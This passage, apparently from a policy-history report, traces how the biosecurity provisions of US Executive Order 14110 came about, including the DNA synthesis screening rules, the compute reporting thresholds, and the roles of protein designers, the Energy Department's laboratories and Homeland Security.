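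The institute issued its announcement on 31 October, when the text of the order was public. It supported screening DNA orders, quoted the White House's fact sheet on the subject, and promised to keep in touch with the agencies responsible for AI safety. It didn't mention the threshold. Perhaps nobody there had read that far into the order within a day, or they had and saw that none of their models came close to the threshold.

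Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church returned to the subject in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, an editorial published in *Science* on 26 January 2024. They warned that "overly restrictive AI regulations" could hold back the field. They thought that protein design tools were so specialized that managing their risks should be fairly straightforward. They also had a lot to protect, since regulators had recently approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine and the first medicine developed through computational protein design.

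They wanted controls on the manufacture of DNA instead. They wrote that suppliers should screen every sequence and keep an encrypted log of everything they make. A newly designed protein may resemble nothing in nature, so a screening system that looks for known dangerous sequences could miss it. Investigators could use the log to trace a new threat to its origin, and knowing about the log might deter people from creating threats. The Seattle summit had produced the same recommendation. The order required screening through the conditions on research grants but did not require a universal log.

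Baker and Church didn't mention the order or its threshold in their editorial, but they wrote that protein design should proceed in a "safe, secure, and trustworthy manner", which repeats the first words of the order's title. The editorial came out three months after the order, so this shows only that the designers knew the order's language by then.

The third public step came in March 2024, when protein scientists released voluntary commitments at Winter RosettaCon, a conference in Boston. GeekWire (2024) reported that more than 100 researchers had signed. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) traced the text to discussions during and after the October summit. The number of signatories passed 170 over the year, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*.

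The signatories promised to report worrying research and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The second promise closely resembles the order's condition for federal grants, which also places the requirement on buyers. The order came first, so the scientists may have borrowed the idea from it, or both may have taken it from the biosecurity specialists who had been promoting screening for years. The Decoder reported that the signatories generally favored open access to AI tools but accepted limits on systems that posed unresolved risks. They described DNA manufacture as the field's main checkpoint, reasoning that a designed protein can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

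Officials probably did consult protein designers before the signing, at least in a loose sense. Stuart and an OSTP biosecurity official took part in NTI's project, and OSTP sent someone to her institute's summit. Google DeepMind's parent company was also in regular contact with the White House, although the public accounts of those talks concern chatbots and other general models. Officials could have learned a lot about protein design from these contacts without asking anyone's opinion of a draft.

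There is no evidence that a designer saw the threshold in advance. But a phone call from an official to a scientist would leave almost no public record, and the White House's files are closed, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that no one was consulted. The designers' later silence is slightly more informative. They wrote about regulation several times in the five months after the signing without mentioning a role in setting the threshold, though they would have had some reason to mention it if they had helped shape a rule for their own field.

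The rule's wording also suggests that nobody in protein design reviewed the clause. A designer could have told officials that universities build many of the leading tools, that most developers give away their weights, and that nobody had agreed on how to red-team a protein model. Officials might have heard all this and ignored it, especially in a temporary rule, but that is less likely.

### The proposed reporting rule of 2024

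The Commerce Department had a chance to correct the threshold in September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement. The proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), was open for public comment until 11 October.

Two law firms' summaries leave it unclear whether the bureau kept the lower threshold. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* described quarterly reports on models above 10^26 operations and gave no separate figure for biology. Mayer Brown (2024) wrote that the proposal "adopts the same threshold as the EO" for models, but gave no number. It noted that the bureau had raised the minimum network speed in the definition of a computing cluster from 100 to 300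 gigabits per second.

The bureau may have dropped the biological threshold. Mayer Brown's lawyers may have meant their sentence to cover both thresholds, but a rule that applied to models a thousand times smaller would have mattered to biotech clients, and a law firm would probably have mentioned it. If the bureau did drop the threshold, that would suggest that the figure had no strong defender in the department that had to enforce it, though it would be little evidence of who had proposed it a year earlier.

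Biosecurity specialists had already concluded that the order left biological tools largely unsupervised. FAS's *Bio x AI* said in its introduction that the government still needed creative ways to oversee them. One contributor, the Oxford researcher Oliver Crook, wrote that there was "little to no oversight" of which tools people could build or what data they could use. He wanted research institutions to review new models with a checklist. To limit the workload, committees would examine only models that met the order's criteria or already fell under the rules for risky biological research.

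The number of tools has since grown a great deal. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. That count includes many kinds of tool besides large sequence models, so it can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's list, but it shows how much of the field a threshold based on computing power could leave out.

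It isn't clear whether any protein designers commented on the proposed reporting rule, but some responded to a separate NIST request about the safety of chemical and biological AI models. Their response (Rosetta Commons, 2025) came from people associated with Rosetta Commons, a consortium that Baker and former members of his laboratory founded in 2003 and that has grown to more than 100 laboratories. In *Rosetta Commons community members submit public comment on safety considerations*, an announcement of 8 January 2025, Curtis (2025) urged the government to work with scientists who understood what the tools could and couldn't do, and suggested that it otherwise risked putting heavy burdens on useful research. He added that the comment was not the consortium's official position.

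The next evening, scientists and policymakers met at the Rockefeller Foundation in Washington for talks on protein design, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025), and a workshop on responsible practice followed the day after. This exchange between the two groups is much better documented than any from before the signing. President Trump revoked the order eleven days after the reception.

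## Why does an AI order contain rules on DNA synthesis screening?

The proposal to screen DNA orders is about twenty years older than Executive Order 14110. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended making research grants conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, which became the executive order's main enforcement tool. By 2023 screening had support from biosecurity specialists, large DNA suppliers and members of Congress from both parties, so the drafters didn't have to invent much. It is harder to explain why the government finally acted in an order about AI.

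### From poliovirus to voluntary guidance

In 2002, three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Virologists had known since the early 1980s that DNA copied from poliovirus could make cells produce the virus, but they needed the virus itself to make the copy. The Stony Brook team needed only the virus's published sequence and short, commercially available strands of DNA. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history by RAND researchers, that difference changed the policy debate.

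Some suppliers started screening orders in these years, although no law required it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared each order with the genomes of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government controls as severe threats. Customers' designs stayed confidential because the company didn't have to send them to an outside database. A person followed up on any order the software flagged.

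In 2004 George Church, the Harvard geneticist who later wrote the *Science* editorial with David Baker, circulated one of the first proposals to screen every DNA order. He also wanted licenses for synthesis machines and their ingredients, and a clearinghouse to look for related orders at other suppliers and report suspicious ones to the police. His proposal covered how to test and fund the system.

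Congress took a blunter approach that December and made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law also covered viruses that shared 85 percent of smallpox's gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could involve them in this crime.

In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a piece of smallpox DNA, which arrived at a house in London. The piece was 78 base pairs long, less than 0.05% of the genome, and scientists had helped the newspaper choose a sequence that posed little hazard. But the story showed that many suppliers screened only some orders or none.

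Six months later the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on risky biological research, called for mandatory common standards for screening sequences, checking customers and keeping records. In Epstein and colleagues' summary, the board also recommended that the government "tie federal funding to use of compliant vendors". Section 4.4(b) of the order used the same mechanism almost 17 years later.

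The government chose a weaker option, voluntary guidance. An interagency group that met from June 2007 recommended it because officials could update it as the science changed and wouldn't have to set up a new regulator. The Department of Health and Human Services published a draft, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), in November 2009 and the final version in October 2010. For the next 13 years, federal policy recommended that suppliers screen but didn't require it.

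### What the suppliers wanted

Seven DNA synthesis companies, including Blue Heron, formed a consortium in the summer of 2006 to make misuse less likely and to lobby for sensible rules before an accident or attack led to bad ones. The consortium worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

The companies disagreed about how much to spend on screening. Five German firms formed a rival association in 2007 and wrote their own code. It required software to compare each order with GenBank, a public database of all known DNA sequences, and an expert to then identify the closest match. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed screening without an expert. Software would check each order against a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which the two companies would keep updating. This method was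 faster and cheaper but would have missed more, and the companies withdrew it within months after criticism.

On 19 November 2009, those two companies and three others announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which had its own protocol for checking sequences and customers. The health department published its draft guidance eight days later. The timing suggests that the companies wanted their own standard in place before the government's. Epstein and colleagues wrote that the industry acted partly to ensure that any federal requirements would be well-reasoned.

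By 2023 most commercial suppliers belonged to the consortium, according to CSET. Members had a commercial reason to want a mandate. The price of DNA had been falling for years, but they still had to pay an expert to review each suspicious order, so a competitor that skipped this step could charge less. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the consortium and leading companies had long called for policies that would "level the playing field". It quoted Emily Leproust, chief executive of Twist Bioscience, as saying that some DNA companies "are not good actors". Twist and another company, Ginkgo, later endorsed screening bills.

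This meant that officials could expect little resistance from the regulated industry, which is unusual, but it doesn't show that the companies lobbied for the order's version of the rule. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) pointed out that large suppliers can more easily afford to comply than small ones and may therefore gain from regulation.

The voluntary system also had gaps unrelated to price. A staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024), which advises Congress, noted that the federal guidance and the consortium's protocol differed. The guidance suggested that suppliers refuse orders of concern and report them to the FBI, but no law required them to. Each company kept its own list of dangerous sequences. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explained that someone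 turned down by one company could try another.

### The proposals of 2022 and 2023

Political interest in screening grew before ChatGPT was released. Mehta and Hopkins, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, counted three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. Six of those 18 came in the year or so before the AI order, although some were broad biodefense strategies. Only one of the six had AI in its title. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Representative Anna Eshoo of California wrote to OSTP and national security officials about the biosecurity risks of AI.

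California had already begun to address gene synthesis through university purchasing. In August 2022 it passed a law on gene synthesis suppliers that applied to its public universities, and in April 2023 the University of California issued guidance on buying synthetic genes and the machines that make them.

Two bills followed in Congress in July 2023, in the same week as the AI companies' voluntary commitments. Senator Ed Markey introduced the *Securing Gene Synthesis Act* (2023), and Eshoo introduced the House version, *H.R. 4702* (2023). Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, proposed a milder bill, the *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023). The table compares both bills with the Federal Register text of the order.

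| | Markey and Eshoo's bill | Hickenlooper and Budd's bill | Section 4.4(b) of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Health department | Health department | OSTP, with NIST and Homeland Security |
| Suppliers | Must screen orders | Receive updated voluntary guidance | Receive a framework that encourages screening |
| Buyers | Federal agencies and anyone with federal funds buy only from verified suppliers | No duty | Life-sciences grantees buy only from suppliers that follow the framework |
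| Checks on suppliers | Health department verifies them and may charge fees | None | Suppliers may attest to their own compliance; Homeland Security stress-tests screening systems |
| Dangerous sequences | Screening above a minimum length, not specified | Health department keeps a list, with public input | OSTP sets criteria; NIST works on databases |

The order's rule for buyers is close to the one in Markey and Eshoo's bill, while its treatment of suppliers is almost as mild as in Hickenlooper and Budd's. The drafters had more than three months before the signing to read both bills, but the order's wording suggests they relied more on the health department. The bills refer to "gene synthesis", while the order uses the department's term from ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, "synthetic nucleic acids". The order also told OSTP to use existing government guidance where appropriate.

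The department began revising that guidance in 2022 and finished before the end of 2023. *Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act* (2023), a summary of the milder bill from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, said in July that the guidance had not been updated since 2010. Federal officials were therefore working out how suppliers should screen at about the time the White House was writing the order. They would have been an obvious source of advice, and so would whoever had advised them.

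Outside groups were asking for much the same thing. In their paper on the classroom exercise with chatbots, Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues at MIT called for all suppliers to screen, and Jeff Alstott of RAND made two recommendations about screening to the Senate in September. NTI, the Johns Hopkins center and the Federation of American Scientists may well have made similar requests. But so many people had asked for screening by then that a request for it in 2023 is very weak evidence of influence. Connecting a group with this part of the order would require a more distinctive proposal, such as a particular test or an unusual division of work between agencies.

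### The four parts of section 4.4(b)

The closest precedent for the OSTP framework is the health department's guidance, which already covered screening of both sequences and customers. The order also called for "verifiable" screening and a way to report suspicious activity to enforcement agencies. It put OSTP in charge and made the health department one of eight agencies and officials OSTP had to consult. This is a little surprising, since the department had written the guidance and both bills would have put it in charge.

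One explanation for why the health department wasn't put in the lead is that the funding condition had to bind many agencies, and the department can't set the terms of the Department of Energy's grants. Another is that White House staff wrote this part themselves. Agencies usually defend their jurisdiction when they comment on a draft, so a provision that began in the health department would probably have kept it in the lead.

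**Technical standards.** The closest precedents for NIST's work with industry are the NSABB's 2006 request for common standards and Hickenlooper and Budd's bill, which offered suppliers technical help and a shared list of sequences. Neither bill mentioned NIST, but the AI order gave it several other tasks, including the guidelines for red-teaming, so the drafters may have chosen it here simply because they were already relying on it. The standards were for suppliers' "possible use", so this part of the order added no obligation.

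The NSABB's 2006 recommendation and Markey and Eshoo's bill are both close precedents for the order's funding condition. The bill went further. It would have covered agencies' own purchases and anyone who received federal money for any purpose, and it would have let the government revoke a violator's research funding. The order named no penalty and left agencies to write the condition into their own grants, with the national security adviser and OSTP coordinating.

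Stress testing has the least precedent of the order's screening rules. Church had described a way of testing a screening system in 2004, and Markey and Eshoo's bill would have had the health department verify suppliers, but neither proposed repeated attempts to find weaknesses in screening. The order calls for "structured evaluation and stress testing", which is close to how it describes the red-teaming of AI models. Someone who had just written rules for testing AI models could easily have applied the same idea to DNA suppliers. That is a guess, but if it is right, stress testing is one place where the AI part of the order affected the content of the screening rules.

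The results of the stress tests were to go each year to the national security adviser, the White House pandemic office and OSTP. Most of the White House's biosecurity officials worked for one of the three, which fits the idea that some of them helped shape this subsection.

### Why the drafters used research grants

Markey and Eshoo's bill would have amended the Public Health Service Act to require a regulation, which suggests they thought existing law was not enough to make suppliers screen. A president can't amend the Act, but agencies can attach conditions to grants without new legislation.

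Grants also give the government a lot of influence over the market. Mehta and Hopkins estimated that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide. A foreign supplier that US regulators couldn't otherwise regulate has to follow the framework if it wants to sell to American universities. A supplier that has paid for a screening system may also find it simplest to screen every customer. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy expected other research funders to adopt the requirement too.

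The main objection is that the condition misses buyers who have no federal funding. CSET wrote in its analysis of the order that fully addressing the danger from lone actors would require legislation to make screening universal. The condition also misses some professional laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States takes place without federal funding.

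Suppliers may not close the gap by themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) argues that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. ARI reported that in recent tests several American companies were willing to ship fragments of select agent viruses to home addresses without asking questions. The funding condition therefore has the most effect on university scientists, few of whom pose any danger, and the least on people who order DNA to their homes.

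Tying screening to federal research grants also fits poorly with the danger from AI that the order describes. Section 3(k) describes models that could help "non-experts" make a weapon, and a non-expert who has learned virology from a chatbot is very unlikely to hold a federal grant. If the drafters had started with that danger, they would probably have tried to reach this person. They seem instead to have added an existing proposal to the order. But they may have seen the mismatch and used grants anyway, because a president had nothing stronger available.

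### Whose preferences prevailed in the 2024 framework?

The order left the technical decisions to OSTP, which published its framework in April 2024. The framework shows whose advice officials followed when they settled the details, but not who wrote section 4.4(b).

The clearest example is the minimum length of DNA that screeners check. Short pieces are more likely to match something dangerous by chance, and an expert then has to investigate each false alarm. But if the minimum is too high, a buyer can order a dangerous sequence in short pieces and join them together. The Stony Brook team had made its poliovirus from short commercial strands.

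OSTP set the minimum length for screening at 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and planned to lower it to 50 in October 2026. *The Guardian*'s 78-nucleotide piece of smallpox would have been too short to screen under the first limit but not the second. Alstott had suggested 50 to the Senate as an example. False alarms had long been the reason for not screening short pieces. The schedule looks like a compromise that gave suppliers two and a half years to prepare before the specialists got the limit they wanted.

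Esvelt has objected that even with a 50-nucleotide screening threshold, an attacker could buy many shorter pieces from different companies and assemble them, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. OSTP's plan for October 2026 included methods for detecting short pieces that someone could join into a dangerous sequence. But a supplier normally sees only its own orders, and the plan included nothing like the clearinghouse that Church had proposed in 2004.

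The method for identifying dangerous sequences came largely from existing practice. According to the Center for Health Security's guide to the framework, the version that applied until October 2026 treated a sequence as being of concern if its best match was a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had an identical sequence. The German companies' code of 2009 also relied on the closest match. The exception for unregulated organisms spared suppliers many false alarms, because dangerous microbes share much of their DNA with harmless relatives.

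Biosecurity specialists had wanted broader screening for years. In 2006 the NSABB suggested that experts consider judging sequences by what they do instead of by which organism they come from, and in their bill Hickenlooper and Budd asked for guidance on sequences that contribute to "toxicity, pathogenicity, or virulence". OSTP accepted the idea but postponed it to October 2026, along with the lower length limit. This was arguably the part most relevant to AI, since a protein made with a biological design tool may not resemble anything on a list. If fear of AI had driven the technical choices, OSTP would have had a strong reason to introduce this part first.

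OSTP chose the easiest enforcement option for suppliers, letting them attest to their own compliance without a government inspector having to confirm it. Markey and Eshoo's bill would have required verification, but it would also have let the health department collect fees to pay for it, which OSTP had no power to do. The order itself had suggested attestation as one way to meet the funding condition, so the drafters had probably accepted this weakness in 2023.

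OSTP revised the framework in September 2024, loosening some requirements and tightening others. Suppliers no longer had to check the legitimacy of customers who ordered certain sequences that posed no known risk, and grantees got a grace period until April 2025. But suppliers now had to check the identity of every customer, and an authorized company representative had to sign the attestation and update it each year.

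### Did AI supply only the occasion?

AI may have prompted officials to act, with biosecurity specialists telling them what to do. The rule's later history suggests that screening didn't depend on AI. On 5 May 2025 President Trump, who had already revoked the AI order, signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It required OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days and was meant to extend screening to privately funded research. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The new framework requires NIST-verified screening of orders of 50 nucleotides or more and takes full effect in October 2027, but it still covers only buyers with federal funding.

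Companies and government bodies supplied the content along with biosecurity specialists. Companies built the first screening systems and worked out much of the method. The NSABB, a federal advisory body, proposed the funding condition, and the health department issued the guidance that OSTP built on. An outside group could have reminded the White House about screening in 2023, but the government had already started this work and not finished it.

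AI probably mattered most for the timing. Mehta and Hopkins explain the recent progress on screening using political scientist John Kingdon's theory that a policy becomes possible when people recognize a problem, a worked-out solution exists, and the politics are favorable. Screening had been a worked-out solution for years, COVID-19 had made biological risk more prominent, and neither party objected to screening. But the bills of 2023 did not become law, and the revised guidance was still voluntary. The president was definitely going to sign the AI order. The theory is plausible here, but it would fit many other policies just as well after the fact, and it doesn't explain who put screening into the draft.

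Someone also had to make the connection between AI and DNA suppliers. Eshoo is one candidate, since she raised AI and biosecurity with OSTP in October 2022 and sponsored a screening bill nine months later. Esvelt is another, since he helped prepare the box of test tubes for the White House briefing in April 2023. Anyone who saw the box could have concluded that the DNA would be easier to control than the chatbot, but there is no public evidence that the people who worked on section 4.4(b) attended the briefing.

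## Did the national laboratories shape the order or only carry it out?

The order assigned much of its work on biological risk to the Department of Energy, which owns 17 national laboratories. The public record doesn't show that anyone at the department or the laboratories wrote a biological provision. However, officials there had asked for some of the work before President Biden signed the order, and one passage reads as though someone from the department had edited it. Much less evidence connects the laboratories with the other biological provisions.

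### The department's tasks

The Department of Energy's biggest task was building the testbeds and evaluation tools in section 4.1(b). The Federal Register text defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism for rigorous and repeatable testing. The department also had to develop "guardrails" to reduce the risks it found. The drafters told it twice in the same paragraph to use existing solutions, so they may have thought it already had some, or doubted that Congress would pay for new ones.

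The department also had a say in the reporting thresholds. The Secretary of Commerce could replace the order's temporary figures, but only after consulting the Secretary of Energy, among others. This was sensible, because the department ran several of the world's fastest supercomputers. The laboratories' main report on AI, Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*, gave the official speed of the fastest, Frontier, as about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, Frontier would reach the order's lower threshold in about a day:

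10^23 ÷ (1.1 × 10^18) ≈ 91,000 seconds ≈ 25 hours

Reaching 10^26 operations would take almost three years. Training an AI model usually uses less precise arithmetic than the official ranking does, so the real times would be shorter.

Finally, the department was to advise Homeland Security on its assessment of CBRN risks and supply some of the experts.

The department's nuclear work explains much of this. A company can test whether its chatbot will answer a question about bomb design, but its staff usually can't tell whether the answer is right, because the correct information is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after the nuclear arsenal, employs people who can check. David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy, told a Senate committee on 7 September 2023 that industry could not know all the relevant threats because much of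 the information belonged to the intelligence and national security agencies (*Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*).

The argument is weaker for biology, where much more of the dangerous knowledge is published. But the laboratories did have biologists. In 2020 the Department of Energy set up a virtual biotechnology laboratory to coordinate their work on COVID-19, and a team led from Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, later trained a language model on virus genomes. The department was a reasonable choice for biological testing, though not the only one.

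### What the laboratories asked for

In 2023 the laboratories mainly wanted research funding. Carter, Feddema and colleagues based their report on workshops the laboratories held in 2022 and proposed six broad uses of AI in science, from speeding up simulations to running experiments with robots. Laboratory staff drew on the report in briefings to Congress. According to Taylor (2023), in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*, they hoped for a program several times the size of the Department of Energy's $1.8 billion supercomputing project.

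The order gave the laboratories some of what they wanted. It told the Department of Energy to help build foundation models for science, energy and national security, and to set up a pilot program to train 500 new researchers by 2025. If the laboratories' report influenced the order, it most likely did so in these research provisions.

Rick Stevens, an associate director at Argonne and one of the report's lead organizers, told an Energy Department advisory committee that summer that the department was "probably not the right organization" to lead on monitoring and regulation. The order gave the Commerce Department the job of collecting company reports, which is consistent with his view, though few people would have expected the Energy Department to get it.

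Stevens did want a role in testing. At the same Senate hearing as Turk, he warned in *Testimony of Rick Stevens* that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI could develop a new biological, chemical or cyber threat. He offered the department as a "trusted neutral party" that could work out how to assess other organizations' models. Regulators could then use its methods. He also wanted secure facilities for examining the models. Section 4.1(b) gave the department roughly the job he described.

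The wording of section 4.1(b) is closer to Turk's testimony. Turk told the senators that the NNSA was "working with industry to analyze AI model outputs and to develop safeguards" against malicious use. The order calls for the same two things, tools to evaluate outputs and guardrails to make them safer. It also lists "nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure, and energy-security threats or hazards". Nonproliferation is an odd entry because it means stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which isn't a threat, but it is the name of one of the department's missions, and Turk used it in a heading. Elsewhere in section 4, the drafters wrote "CBRN" instead.

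Someone at the department probably supplied or edited this list, although a White House official could have copied the terms from a briefing paper. Turk's testimony may also resemble the list because he was describing a plan that officials had already agreed on. Departments normally clear their testimony with the White House budget office, and Turk said his department was working "under the leadership of the White House".

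None of this explains why biology was in the list. The testing that Turk described as under way was nuclear, and he mentioned biological weapons only as one of several risks. That October, the Department of Energy (2023) published slides from a laboratory presentation that listed "Biosecurity and Novel Agents" among AI's global security risks. The laboratories therefore knew of the danger, but by then so did nearly everyone else working on the subject.

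The Argonne team is a possible source for the lower reporting threshold. Its members were among the few people in or close to the federal government who had trained a large model on biological sequences, and they would have known how much computing such models needed. But there is no evidence that anyone asked them. Stevens didn't mention a threshold to the Senate, and the order required the Commerce Department to consult the Energy Department only on later changes.

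### What the department said afterwards

The Department of Energy did not claim to have shaped the order, though it had every reason to publicize such a role. The day after the signing, its announcement, *Innovation, Safety, and Security* (2023), described the department's role as "carrying out" the president's instructions. The announcement also reversed the roles in one of the biological tasks, saying that the department and OSTP would assess the CBRN risks in consultation with Homeland Security, when the order put Homeland Security in charge. The most likely explanation is haste. An earlier draft of the order could have divided the work differently, but nothing else suggests this.

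Helena Fu, who ran the department's new technology office, gave the House a similar account six weeks later. In *Testimony of Helena Fu* (2023), she said the order "charges the Department with many critical responsibilities", including helping to set the technical conditions for company reporting. Fu had earlier been a senior technology official on the National Security Council (McDonnell, 2023, *The US has a new plan for wielding AI to fight climate*). She could have linked the department to the drafters, but her former job is no better evidence of that than former jobs were in RAND's case.

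Fu reused much of Turk's text but changed one important sentence. Turk had said in September that the NNSA was working with industry to develop safeguards. Fu said only that the work would "inform potential future development of mitigations". This suggests that the testing program was at an early stage when Biden signed the order, and perhaps that Turk had oversold it.

The best-known tests came after the order. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA began checking in April 2024 whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment before. In FedScoop's interview *Deputy Energy secretary sees role in counteracting AI industry’s ‘profit motive’*, Turk cited the department's relationship with Anthropic. The article also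 mentions joint bioscience research by OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory. An agreement from 2024 can't have influenced a text from October 2023, though such partnerships may be a sign of close ties between the laboratories and AI companies, as people sometimes suggest.

A 2024 presidential memorandum made the NNSA the government's lead for testing AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, but gave the Department of Energy only a coordinating role on chemical and biological ones, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. This division showed what the White House thought the department was best at. If the laboratories had pushed hard in 2023 to take charge of biological testing, they still didn't have that role a year later.

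### The studies and the Senate bill

The idea for the two studies that Section 4.4(a) commissioned may have come from Congress. In July 2023 Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd, who each sponsored one of that month's bills on DNA synthesis, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2023) presented it as a response to growing warnings that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons.

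| | Markey and Budd's bill | Homeland Security assessment | National Academies study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The health department's preparedness office | Homeland Security, consulting the Energy Department and OSTP | The Academies, under a Defense Department contract |
| Dangers covered | New pathogens, biological weapons and chemical weapons | All CBRN threats, with a focus on biology | Biological risks |
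| AI models named | Open-source models and large language models | None; Homeland Security was to identify the risky types | Generative models trained on biological data |
| Deadline | None | 180 days | 120 days to sign the contract; none for the study |
| Result | Possibly a summary in the national health security strategy | A report to the president on how to regulate risky models | Advice on reducing risks, handling federal data and using AI for defense |

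The bill and the order share little beyond the idea of a risk assessment. The bill has no equivalent of the order's clauses on federal data or biological models, and it doesn't ask anyone to recommend regulation. It also made little progress, and ProPublica's *S.2399* (2023) lists its referral to a committee on 19 July as the latest major action. The order's drafters could have read the bill, but they didn't need it to write the biological provisions.

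The biggest difference is who would do the work. The senators would have relied on the health department, while the order gave it no direct part in either study. Its only connection to them was an instruction that Homeland Security consider, where appropriate, the results of the health department's separate work on AI. This suggests that security officials designed the studies, or at least won the argument over who would run them. An official at the health department, which had plenty of experience with dangerous pathogens, would probably have asked for a larger role.

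The sentence about Homeland Security's experts also has a small similarity to the Energy Department's task. Both allow evaluators to examine dangerous capabilities only to guard against them. The same person may have written both, or a lawyer may have added the condition to each. An international treaty bans developing biological weapons, so a government that tests whether AI can design one has good reason to make its defensive purpose clear.

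The National Academies study had precedents as well. A biography the National Academies published for the project mentions the earlier studies "Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology" (2018) and "Safeguarding the Bioeconomy" (2020), so an official who wanted something similar on AI had a model to follow. The Defense Department also seems to have already had a suitable contract. The contract number printed in the finished study follows the format for an open-ended contract from fiscal year 2023, which ended a month before the order was signed. This could explain why the drafters assigned the study to Defense, but it doesn't show that Defense asked for it.

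### What the studies concluded

Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished a report in late April 2024, and the department published it in June, MeriTalk reported. The contributors included experts from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and outside testing groups, according to CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024). The order had told the department to consult these groups.

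The report warned that wide access to advanced AI could make it easier for attackers to "conceptualize and conduct" CBRN attacks, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). It found that AI developers tested their models differently, and it linked the danger to weaknesses in existing biological and chemical security rules. Many of its recommendations aimed to get agencies to agree on the threat and on what to classify. FedScoop reported that the report also called for "granular release practices", which would give developers options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

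GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* reports that one recommendation was for a safe harbor that would let people report vulnerabilities to the government without fear of prosecution. Jeff Alstott of RAND had suggested to the Senate in September 2023 a safe harbor for sharing safety problems, but section 4 of the order left it out. RAND does research for Homeland Security, so the idea may have reached the department that way, though security researchers had wanted similar protections for years.

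The National Academies published their study, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in 2025. The committee looked at three ways someone might misuse AI: to design harmful molecules such as toxins, to make an existing pathogen more virulent, and to design a virus from scratch. It concentrated on threats that could spread from person to person and cause an epidemic or pandemic.

The committee opposed blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks, according to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a researcher's summary. It preferred that people decide in advance what to do if a particular danger appears. It also regarded biological data as the best early sign of what AI would soon be able to do, and found that good datasets were scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to the same series' *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models*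 (2026). This finding raises doubts about the order's lower threshold, which counted computing operations and ignored the quality of the data.

The laboratories don't appear to have dominated the study. The National Academies' committee biographies list Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, as a co-chair. The project's biographies also include Patrick Boyle, who had worked at the biotechnology company Ginkgo and held a biosecurity fellowship at Johns Hopkins. The Academies trusted the committee to answer the questions in 2024, but its membership doesn't show who wrote them in 2023.

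### Who asked for the data clauses?

The order deals with federal biological data twice, in the Academies' questions about pathogen and "omics" data and in the security reviews of section 4.7. There is no public account of who asked for either. Many people could have seen the problem, since, as CSET pointed out, the government owns, helps to fund or contributes to some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures.

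Someone who knew federal data law probably helped write section 4.7. It cites the act that requires agencies to publish their data, and lists the danger of combining datasets that are harmless on their own among the security considerations for publication. The White House budget office oversees this area, so it is a plausible source for the framework. The mention of CBRN weapons could have come from any of the security agencies listed as advisers. The health department wasn't among the advisers, even though its National Institutes of Health runs GenBank, the public DNA database.

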